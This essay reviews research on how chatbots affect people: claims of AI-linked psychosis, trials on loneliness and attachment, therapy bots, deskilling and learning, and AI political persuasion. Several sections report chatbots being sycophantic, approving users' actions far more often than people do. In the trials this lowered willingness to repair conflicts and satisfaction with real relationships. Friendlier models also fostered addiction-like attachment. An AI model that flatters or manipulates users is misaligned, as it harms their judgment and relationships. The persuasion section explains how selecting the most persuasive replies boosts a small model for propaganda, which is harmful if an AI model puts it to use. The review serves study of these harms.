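More than a billion people use chatbots, and many of them will become psychotic for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. If 30 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, that would be 360,000 people among 1.2 billion users. Many of them would have talked to a chatbot beforehand, often about whatever was preoccupying them, and their chats would look alarming afterwards. The Human Line Project, a support group, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote. Hundreds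 of cases are roughly what one could expect to find even if chatbots had no effect.

People have also long built new technology into their delusions. A classic 1919 paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, sometimes through invisible wires. The 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use may be modern examples.

Some psychiatrists are sceptical because they haven't seen the surge in patients that news reports led them to expect. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, expected a surge at his clinic that never came (Harvard Gazette, 2026). Clinicians at Vanderbilt, however, began their study after seeing more patients with delusions related to AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

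We can't infer much about the total from either impression. If chatbots raised the number of first episodes among their users by 10 percent, that would be 36,000 more people a year on the assumption above. A clinic that normally sees 100 first episodes would see 110, but such a count typically varies by about 10 by chance alone, so the staff couldn't be expected to notice the increase.

The base rate objection is a strong reason not to infer causes from collections of cases, but it isn't evidence that chatbots are harmless. To answer it, researchers could compare how often psychosis begins in chatbot users and in similar non-users. They would need very large samples and would have to allow for the possibility that people who are becoming ill start using chatbots more.

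Chat logs can help establish the order of events. If a patient voiced a delusion before the chatbot endorsed it, the chatbot can't have started it, though it may have made it worse. Researchers in San Francisco and at Stanford plan to compare patients' chats with their medical histories, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

If GPT-4o's flattery made people ill, new cases should have risen after its release in May 2024. Clinicians at Vanderbilt documented 24 of the 28 cases after that date. Those months made up 57 percent of the period the researchers searched, so an even spread would have put 16 cases there. Growth in chatbot use and clinicians' greater awareness could account for the other eight.

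Courts face the same question about individual people. In November 2025 two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had caused dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. The parents of the 16-year-old in Carlini's essay had already sued the company, and a 2024 suit alleges that the companion service Character.AI was responsible for a teenager's suicide. Moore and colleagues report that in December 2025, 42 state attorneys general demanded that chatbot developers add safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". These claims, like those in the suits against Google and in Florida's suit against OpenAI, are allegations. Even a good estimate of how often chatbots harm people would not establish whether one caused a particular death.

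### Trials with ordinary users

Randomised trials avoid the base rate problem because researchers assign people to chatbots by chance, so the groups should otherwise be alike. A trial with a few thousand people is too small to detect an effect on psychosis, but it can measure loneliness, attachment and how people treat each other.

In one of the earliest large trials, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

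On average, participants ended up 0.02 points less lonely on a four-point scale and socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so a holiday or the season could have produced both changes. The differences between the groups were also small. For the same amount of use, people with a voice chatbot were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than those who typed, and people who discussed personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics.

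People in the trial who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally. The trial can't show whether longer use made them lonelier, because participants chose how long to chat beyond the minimum, and lonely people may chat more.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how much a chatbot behaved like a friend. They identified a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, that made it act warm, emotional and interested in the user. They added or subtracted this pattern in measured amounts to create five versions of the chatbot. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

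People at first found the friendlier versions more engaging by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but the gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. Yet over the whole month, users of the friendlier versions were more attached than users of the colder ones. They were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and wanted future AI companionship more.

Twenty-three percent of participants came to like the chatbot less but want it more, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a friendlier version instead of a colder one, and one more for every 11 when they also discussed emotional topics. The pattern comes from participants' ratings and is an early warning sign rather than a diagnosis of addiction.

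Friendlier versions also lifted people's mood briefly, but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health after a month. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05 either way, so the trial rules out all but very small average effects. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A rough comparison with people who had chatted only once suggests that the emotional conversations did no harm and the political ones did some good, perhaps because they were a more useful way to spend the time.

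Sycophancy has clearer effects on how people judge their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. Their 2025 preprint gives detailed results for two of them.

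In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship. In the other, 804 people read about an invented conflict and a single AI reply, and the effects were larger, at about 2 and 1.5 points. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher in quality and were more willing to return. The sycophantic chatbot in the live experiment approved of users' actions about as often as commercial models do, so the comparison is realistic. But the experiments measured people's intentions straight afterwards, and many participants may have apologised later.

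Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,364 Americans for a three-week trial, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Most of them discussed personal dilemmas in 12 sessions with a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to be sycophantic, neutral or challenging. The rest used no chatbot.

Users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one, with average ratings of 5.51 and 5.70 out of 7. The effect size (d) was 0.20 standard deviations, which means that a random user of the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied than a random user of the neutral one about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. The two groups didn't differ in emotional wellbeing or in how much time they spent with other people.

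The drop in satisfaction seems to come from comparing other people with the AI. People who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the AI, with a gap of 0.56 points. The gap was only 0.13 points among those who used the sycophantic chatbot, and this difference statistically explained about 41 percent of the drop. The effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties. This matters for total harm because typical users far outnumber vulnerable ones, so even a small effect on them can add up.

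The researchers had picked dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, so sycophancy could do more harm than in an average chat. On the other hand, the study lasted only three weeks, and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that memory could strengthen such effects, but so far there is little evidence for this. Kirk and colleagues gave half of their participants a chatbot with access to earlier chats. This made no difference to emotional or social health, although those participants came to see the chatbot as a little more like a friend.

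### Would a more capable model change these results?

All these experiments changed a chatbot's behaviour while keeping its capability roughly the same, and that change was enough to affect people. A stronger model that approved of its users just as often would probably have similar effects, or larger ones if its approval were more persuasive, while one that approved less often should do less harm. Repeating the trials with current models would show which of these cases is closer to the truth.

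Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones behaved more like friends, by almost 1 point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a dose of 0.28 of the pattern they had added to Llama. Attachment was strongest at a dose of 0.5, while at the full dose of 1, people found the chatbot off-putting and became less attached. If the trend continued, models would become more habit-forming before they became off-putting, and a developer who tracks what users like would have a reason to stop at the most habit-forming point.

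Users' preferences push in the same direction. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions without labels, 55 percent wanted to keep using the sycophantic one. They felt that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, though they didn't think it gave more useful advice. But users in the longer trial by Kirk and colleagues gradually came to like the colder versions more, so a developer who asked people after a month instead of after one conversation might build a different product.

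### Chatbots as treatment

Developers also build chatbots to treat mental illness. The best-known trial tested Therabot, a generative AI chatbot, on American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Moore and colleagues report in their survey of earlier research that these adults' symptoms fell significantly more than those of people on a waiting list.

Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list is a weak test of whether the AI itself works. People who receive any treatment may improve because they expect to, or because they finally have a daily routine for dealing with their problems. But waiting is the real alternative for a patient who can't get a therapist, and the trial suggests that such a patient could be better off with the chatbot. It doesn't show whether someone who already has a good therapist should switch.

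Other studies compare written replies. In one that Moore and colleagues describe, readers struggled to tell a chatbot's replies from a therapist's and rated the chatbot's as more empathetic. In another, clinical psychologists judged chatbots' answers to people seeking support on Reddit to be as empathetic as those of other users. These results show that chatbots can write replies that a distressed person might want to read. They are weaker evidence of good therapy, because a therapist sometimes has to tell patients what they don't want to hear, and people also gave higher ratings to the sycophantic replies that made them less willing to repair a relationship.

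Therabot's good results also don't extend to the chatbots most people use. In a survey that Moore and colleagues cite, 24 percent of American adults said they had used chatbots for mental health. Kirk and colleagues found that most Britons who turned to AI for companionship or emotional support used general products such as ChatGPT. When people talked about their emotions with a general chatbot for a month, their emotional health did not improve. Ibrahim and colleagues cite another trial (Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but were no better off.

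Greater capability might help a therapy chatbot more than a general one. A stronger model may be better at following a treatment plan over several weeks and at detecting when a patient is getting worse. This is a guess, because none of these trials compared a stronger therapy chatbot with a weaker one. Researchers could test it fairly easily by giving two groups of patients the same treatment plan, one group using an old model and the other a new one.

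## How better answers affect thinking and learning

A chatbot that gives fewer bad replies is safer for someone in distress, but better replies can create a new problem for people who use one to think and learn. As a model improves, checking its answers takes the same effort but turns up fewer errors, so it is reasonable for users to check less. However, checking is also practice, and people who stop may lose the ability to recognise an error.

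### When a better model lets more errors through

Let a be the share of a model's answers that are right, and c the share of its errors that the user catches. The share of all answers that are wrong and get past the user is then

(1 − a)(1 − c).

Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time and the user catches 70 percent of its errors. Then 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent of the answers are errors that the user misses. If the model's accuracy rises to 90 percent, but the user relaxes and catches only 10 percent of the errors, that share rises to 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 percent. The user now misses 50 percent more errors, even though the model makes half as many. At that catch rate, accuracy has to pass about 93 percent before the user misses fewer errors than with the old model.

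Even a user who checks nothing lets through only the errors the model makes. In this example, any model that is right more than 94 percent of the time therefore leaves fewer errors than the old one did, even if the user stops checking. Reduced checking matters most with models that are good enough to trust but still wrong fairly often. Models may stay in that range for years if users give them harder tasks as they improve.

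In practice, people can catch fewer than half of an AI's errors. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. They rejected 44 percent of its wrong advice when they saw the advice in one format and 35 percent in another, so they accepted wrong advice in 14 to 16 percent of all cases. The second format also led people to accept more of the correct advice, so it made them more trusting but no better at telling good advice from bad.

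Participants in the same experiment also rejected correct answers, a problem the formula leaves out. Across all formats, they overruled the AI wrongly in 20.8 percent of cases and rightly in only 9.7 percent. They would have been right 75 percent of the time if they had accepted every answer, but with their own judgment added, they could have been right at most 64 percent of the time.

People can also trust an inaccurate AI too much. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments with an AI whose advice was usually wrong. People who could consult it almost stopped answering "I don't know". Without a reward for accuracy, they were right about a third as often as people who had no AI, and they felt more confident. Paying them for accuracy made them consult the AI less and answer better, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than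 people without it. A more accurate model would help users like these, because they already check so little that they could hardly become less careful.

### Recruiters with a good AI and a worse one

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a mathematical model of reduced checking and tests it on professional recruiters. In the model, a recruiter must decide whether a candidate is good. The recruiter can accept an AI's opinion or investigate, which always reveals the truth but takes effort. The model expresses this effort, C, as a fraction of the value of a correct decision. Investigating is worthwhile only when the chance that the AI is wrong about the candidate is greater than C. With a more accurate AI, fewer candidates are worth investigating.

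If half the candidates are good and C is 10 percent, the model's equations give these results:

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Candidates the recruiter doesn't investigate | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% | 59% | 1.6% |
| 94% | 80% | 1.1% |
| 97% | 90% | 0.7% |

Wrong decisions first become more common as the AI improves, then rarer. The recruiter in this model acts reasonably, because the time she saves matters more to her than the extra mistakes. But a good candidate she wrongly rejects doesn't benefit from that saved time.

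Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. He built the applications from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical ability, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters worked either without AI or with an AI that was right about 75 percent, about 85 percent, or 100 percent of the time, and he told them how accurate it was. The AIs were prediction programs rather than language models, but this is one of the few experiments that varied the quality of the AI at random.

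Recruiters whose AI was 75 percent accurate spent more time on each application than those whose AI was 85 percent accurate. They also did better on a score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The difference in the number of correct decisions was not statistically significant.

A calculation by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration* makes the economist's result look less alarming. Recruiters were right about 72.3 percent of the time without AI, 75.4 percent with the weaker AI and 74.4 percent with the stronger one. The stronger AI alone would have scored 85 percent. It was wrong in 15 percent of cases and its users were wrong in about 26 percent, so in at least 11 percent of cases they must have overruled it when it was right. Recruiters made more errors by trusting the stronger AI too little than by trusting it too much.

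Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would appear in a repeat of the experiment, partly because the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as percentages, with one said to have performed "very well" and the other only "well". He is more confident about the difference in time and effort. So the experiment is decent evidence that people work less hard alongside a better AI, but weak evidence that the joint result gets worse.

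### Performance with the tool and without it

The formula for slipped errors takes the catch rate as given, but the catch rate depends on skill as well as effort. Someone who checks half of a model's answers and recognises 80 percent of the errors in them catches 40 percent of all errors. If lack of practice halves her ability to recognise errors, she catches only 20 percent while checking as often as before. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, slipped errors then rise from 6 to 8 percent of all answers.

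The formula also doesn't cover how people do without the tool, as in an exam, or when a problem is too hard for it. To find out, researchers have to test people without the AI, both soon after they have used it and much later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that company data on AI use can't show this, because the data mostly show people using abilities they already have. Trials can measure learning, but only in small groups.

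A trial in school mathematics shows how far practice and learning can diverge. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial covered four 90-minute sessions. Some students practised alone, some with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a version that gave hints without revealing the answer. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results compared with students who practised alone:

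| | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower score |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | No difference |

A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought that both groups were learning very fast. The hints prevented the loss but did not raise test scores, even though the students who received them solved more than twice as many practice problems. Both chatbots used the same model, so the difference in test scores came from how Bastani and colleagues set up each chatbot.

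### A perfectly accurate assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) in effect tested whether this kind of harm disappears when models stop making mistakes. The researchers ran three trials with 1,222 Americans and GPT-5, and gave the model the correct solution to every problem in advance. Participants could type "answer?" and get a right answer at once. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems.

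| Share of final problems solved | Had used GPT-5 | Had worked alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The gap measured in the first trial is probably too large, because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with the AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. In the second trial, everyone first took a short test without help, which removed this bias. The gap remained but was smaller.

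People who had used GPT-5 also gave up more often. In the reading trial, they skipped 8 percent of the final questions, while those who had worked alone skipped 1 percent. In the second fractions trial, the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

In the study by Liu and colleagues, people who had used an assistant that made no errors still did worse after losing it, so greater accuracy alone doesn't prevent this effect. They wouldn't have forgotten how to subtract fractions in a quarter of an hour. They had probably missed some practice, and some may have been annoyed to lose the assistant, especially as their pay didn't depend on right answers. The researchers tested them immediately, so the effect could have vanished by the next day.

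In the second trial, later scores differed widely depending on how people had used the assistant. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76 percent, about the same as people who had worked without an assistant. The few who had access to the assistant but never used it solved 89 percent. These groups had done about equally well on the first test, but people chose whether and how to use the assistant, so part of the difference may reflect how motivated they were.

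### Programmers who learn on the job

Losing practice is more serious when people need the missing skill to supervise the AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to write two short programs with Trio, a software library that none of them had used. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which was capable of writing both programs in full. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

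The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points (the paper reports 17 percent). They did not finish significantly faster, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap was largest in finding faults in code. The group without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is good practice for checking an AI's work.

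Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years, so the loss wasn't limited to beginners. It involved something new to all of them, and the study doesn't show that they became worse at anything they already knew.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the people with the assistant by how they had used it:

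| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find and fix faults | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

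These groups are tiny, and a score of 86 percent from two people is weak evidence. But the programmers who asked only about concepts were nearly as fast as those who had the assistant write all the code, and they knew far more at the end.

Researchers also struggle to keep participants from using AI. In two pilot studies, about a quarter to a third of the participants who were supposed to work without it used it despite a warning. If this happens in unsupervised online studies, the groups with and without AI become more alike, and researchers may underestimate AI's effect.

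### Students who learned more with AI

GPT-4o, the model the programmers used, has also improved learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use AI. All of them then took a test without it, and another a week later.

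Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. Some students broke the rules on that test, which may account for about a fifth of the gain. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the gain was 3.9 points. The essays these students then wrote without help were also somewhat better. The second week's results are promising but fall just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

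Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other experiments on AI and learning. The average gain was 0.19 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of 0.08 to 0.29. That means a randomly chosen student with AI would outscore a randomly chosen student without it about 55 percent of the time. Many of these experiments tested specially designed tutors, so the average may overstate the gain from the chatbots students normally use.

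As with the programmers, how students used AI seems to matter. Most of those who used it asked it to explain things. The 9 percent who only had it do the work, probably fewer than ten people, handed in much better essays on the day, but a week later their advantage was gone. Better evidence comes from six experiments in which researchers steered learners towards a particular way of using the same tool. In four of them, people who had to do more of the thinking themselves later scored higher, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

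Other trials find little effect either way. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who had practised with an AI later got 62 percent of the questions right, compared with 65 percent for people who had practised without one, a difference that could be due to chance. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that adults with less education did slightly better just after losing access to AI than those who had never had it, and that more educated adults were not harmed.

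### The time students save

The undergraduates had the same amount of time to study with or without AI. At home, a student who finishes early can stop, and studying for less time may be the main reason AI reduces learning.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines this with records from a commercial mathematics platform that extend nearly three years past ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that a chatbot can easily solve with problems that it can't, and work that students did alone with work they did under supervision. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), study time on the easily solved problems fell sharply after ChatGPT appeared, and students later remembered less on supervised tests. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so other changes over those years could have contributed, but to explain these results they would have had to affect mainly the problems that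 chatbots can solve.

A study of Chinese secondary students described by Contractor and Reyes fits this explanation. Exam scores fell mostly among the AI users who finished their homework fastest. Those who spent as long on it as students who didn't use AI scored just as well on the exam.

Students may not notice when AI harms their learning, or may overestimate how much it helps. In one experiment, undergraduates in the group without AI thought that using it would have raised their scores on a test a week later by 25.5 points, more than six times the measured gain. Those who had been allowed to use AI guessed 3 points, which was about right.

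### Do experts lose skills they already have?

These trials mostly measured what people failed to learn, so strictly speaking they are not about deskilling, the loss of skills people already have. A more direct test comes from doctors who examine the bowel for polyps, which can turn into cancer. Hospitals have introduced software that marks possible polyps on the video as the doctor watches. These programs are image detectors rather than language models, but they create the same temptation to pay less attention.

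Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres began using AI in other colonoscopies. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. However, the two periods involved different patients. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and that the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, although a loss of skill would be expected to reduce it.

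A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | With AI | After |
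|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors appear to have kept some of their improvement, mostly because the three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did few examinations in the last period. Even if every doctor had returned to their earlier rate, the group's figure would have risen to about 36 percent. After adjusting for differences between doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group was significantly better or worse than before.

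The two studies conflict less than they appear to. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by an estimated 31 percent, with a margin of error from 11 to 47 percent. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are compatible with a change between a 24 percent fall and a 12 percent rise. A fall of 11 to 24 percent would fit both studies, although they counted slightly different things. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. Losing access to a tool may affect people more if it had helped them more.

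### Brain activity and surveys

Some of the evidence people cite for a decline in thinking is weaker than these trials. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays, some of them with ChatGPT. According to PAUSE, ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions, remembered less of what they had written, and felt less ownership of it. Some of the effect remained when they later wrote without help, but *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 people took part in that last session.

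Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, criticise Kosmyna and colleagues' small sample, analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistent reporting of results. Less brain activity also doesn't show that a person has become less able to think. Someone who lets a chatbot write an essay is doing less work, so one would expect less brain activity.

In a study of 666 people (Gerlich, 2025), those who used AI tools more did worse on critical thinking, especially younger people. That could mean AI weakens critical thinking, or that people who dislike hard thinking use AI more.

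### Calculators and skills that people no longer need

People have long handed mental work to notes, calculators and search engines without obvious disaster. Faster AI, Uneven Frontier summarizes the debate fairly. It weighs the evidence of harm, which consists of one disputed field study and some small or correlational findings, against a large body of contrary evidence from earlier technologies.

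*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which tools do serious damage only above a certain level of capability, and calculators fall below it. That would explain why calculators were a poor precedent for large language models. But the model predicted a larger fall in international mathematics scores over two decades than the 5.6 percent that occurred. The paper counts this failed prediction as support for the model, on the grounds that calculators must be safe, which makes the model hard to test.

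A better reason for doubting the comparison with calculators is that language models can leave less for the user to do. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a student still has to decide what to calculate. A language model can do that part too, and write the explanation.

One can also argue that performance without the tool hardly matters if the tool is always available. If the 48 percent gain with the chatbot and the 17 percent loss without it in the Turkish study were comparable, a student would come out ahead by having the chatbot at least 26 percent of the time (0.26 × 48 ≈ 0.74 × 17). Most people have a phone with them far more often than that. An adult who only needs the answer to a fraction problem probably loses nothing important by relying on the tool.

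The argument is weaker for children, because learning fractions prepares them for algebra. Liu and colleagues make this point about arithmetic and reading. A student who skips the practice may be unable to follow the next course or to judge whether an AI has answered the right question.

Shen and Tamkin think remembering the exact syntax of a programming language will matter less in future, but that people who check AI-written code will still need to understand it and find its faults. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* describes "cognitive debt", the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of its own software. Each programmer can be productive while the team becomes unable to fix faults that the AI can't fix.

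Where unaided skill matters, institutions can still test for it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers on a website that doesn't enforce AI restrictions. It identified those who reached major international contests, which ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns suggest that the contests' qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to supplement their practice and exclude those who use it to replace practice. This protects the contests but doesn't help the people who fail to qualify.

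### What a stronger model would change

None of these trials randomly assigned people to weaker or stronger language models, so the effect of progress itself is still unmeasured. The results so far don't consistently improve or worsen with the model's capability, and they depended more on how people used the model than on which model it was. GPT-4 lowered test scores when used as an ordinary chatbot but not when used as a tutor. GPT-4o helped undergraduates a little and hurt programmers.

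A model's capability affects how people use it. Contractor and Reyes describe a student who can learn from the AI or have it write the essay. The student hands over the writing if the AI's essay is good enough compared with their own, unless they care more about learning the subject. As the model improves, handing over the work therefore appeals to more students, including good ones who would once have written a better essay themselves. The model also becomes better at teaching students who want to learn from it.

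People probably hand over more of their work when help is cheaper and more convenient. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment with a simulated assistant. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the assistant was gone. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses from agents than from the chat assistant they tested, because users of an agent don't have to stop and work out what to ask.

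Developers and teachers can reduce the risk that people learn less when they use AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, feedback that prompted people to reflect on their learning led them to ask for fewer complete solutions, and they did better later without the AI. Rewarding them for effort had no significant effect. In a small statistics course described in *Beyond Access* (2026), students who were guided in using a chatbot scored 23 points higher on a quiz taken without help than students with no chatbot, and probably higher than students who could use it however they liked. The guided group had no consistent advantage on practice work done with the chatbot, so a company that judged its product by how well people do while using it would have little reason to add the guidance.

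## Persuasion and political belief

A model that can explain gene editing can also argue for a political party, a war or a conspiracy theory. If more capable models change more minds, progress gives whoever controls the best models more influence over voters. Researchers can test fairly directly whether more capable models are more persuasive, because an opinion can change within ten minutes and a survey can record the change.

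### How researchers measure a change of mind

In a typical experiment, some participants read a message or talk to a chatbot that argues for a position, such as requiring Medicaid recipients to work. A control group gets no such argument. Everyone then rates their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' averages. If the control group averages 50 and the others average 60, the effect is 10 percentage points.

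A 10-point effect could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that one person in ten went from total disagreement to total agreement. It doesn't necessarily mean that 10 percent of people changed sides, since someone who moves from 20 to 30 still disagrees. It also doesn't measure votes, since a person can become more favorable to a policy and still vote for the party that opposes it.

### A larger model writes a slightly better leaflet

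*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested short written messages on 25,982 Americans in spring 2024. The researchers had 24 models write 720 messages on ten policy questions. The open models ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers gave them all the same brief post-training so that differences would come mainly from size. They also included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose makers haven't published their sizes.

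A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. The effect grew by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large gained

1.26 × ln 10 ≈ 2.9 points.

Going from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters adds no more persuasiveness than going from 1 billion to 10 billion, though it costs far more. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, and no model was significantly more persuasive than messages written by people.

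Even that curve may overstate the gains from very large models. The best-fitting curve flattens sooner and predicts a gain of only 1.25 points between 300 billion and 30 trillion parameters. Another curve, which fitted somewhat less well, predicts a gain of as much as 5 points, so the ceiling is likely but not certain.

Larger models may have been more persuasive because they more reliably wrote legible messages that stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Hackenburg and colleagues scored the messages on these criteria, and models that often failed them persuaded nobody. Once the researchers controlled for the scores, size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness. They ran this analysis after the fact, and something else that comes with size could explain the result. But the two best models already had perfect scores in 2024, so later models could not have improved on them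 in this way.

### Conversations, and the training behind them

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) examines persuasion by chatbots, which, unlike leaflets, can answer objections. Its three experiments had 76,977 British participants by the published count, and covered 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more. A smaller American study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), had found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but the British experiments were large enough to detect differences that a small study would miss.

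The researchers measured size by training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model's first stage of training. They compared its effect with those of other changes:

| Change | Gain in points | Effect without it | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 | 10.6 | 15% |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 | 8.6 | 41% |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 | 7.3 | 32% |
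| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 | 27% |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 | 8.5 | 5% |

The second row compares versions of GPT-4o from August 2024 and March 2025. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 points, a developer who relied on compute alone would need about 160 times as much to gain 3.5 points. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger.

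For the third row, the researchers trained a separate model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At every turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the program sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, this raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, matching the August version of GPT-4o. Such a model can run on a laptop, so safeguards in the leading companies' products wouldn't stop someone from using it for propaganda. The same method added only 0.6 points to the companies' own models, perhaps because their replies vary less, leaving less to choose from.

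These results don't fully separate persuasiveness from progress, because OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o may have made it more capable as well as more persuasive. But they are evidence against the idea that persuasiveness rises automatically as developers build larger models.

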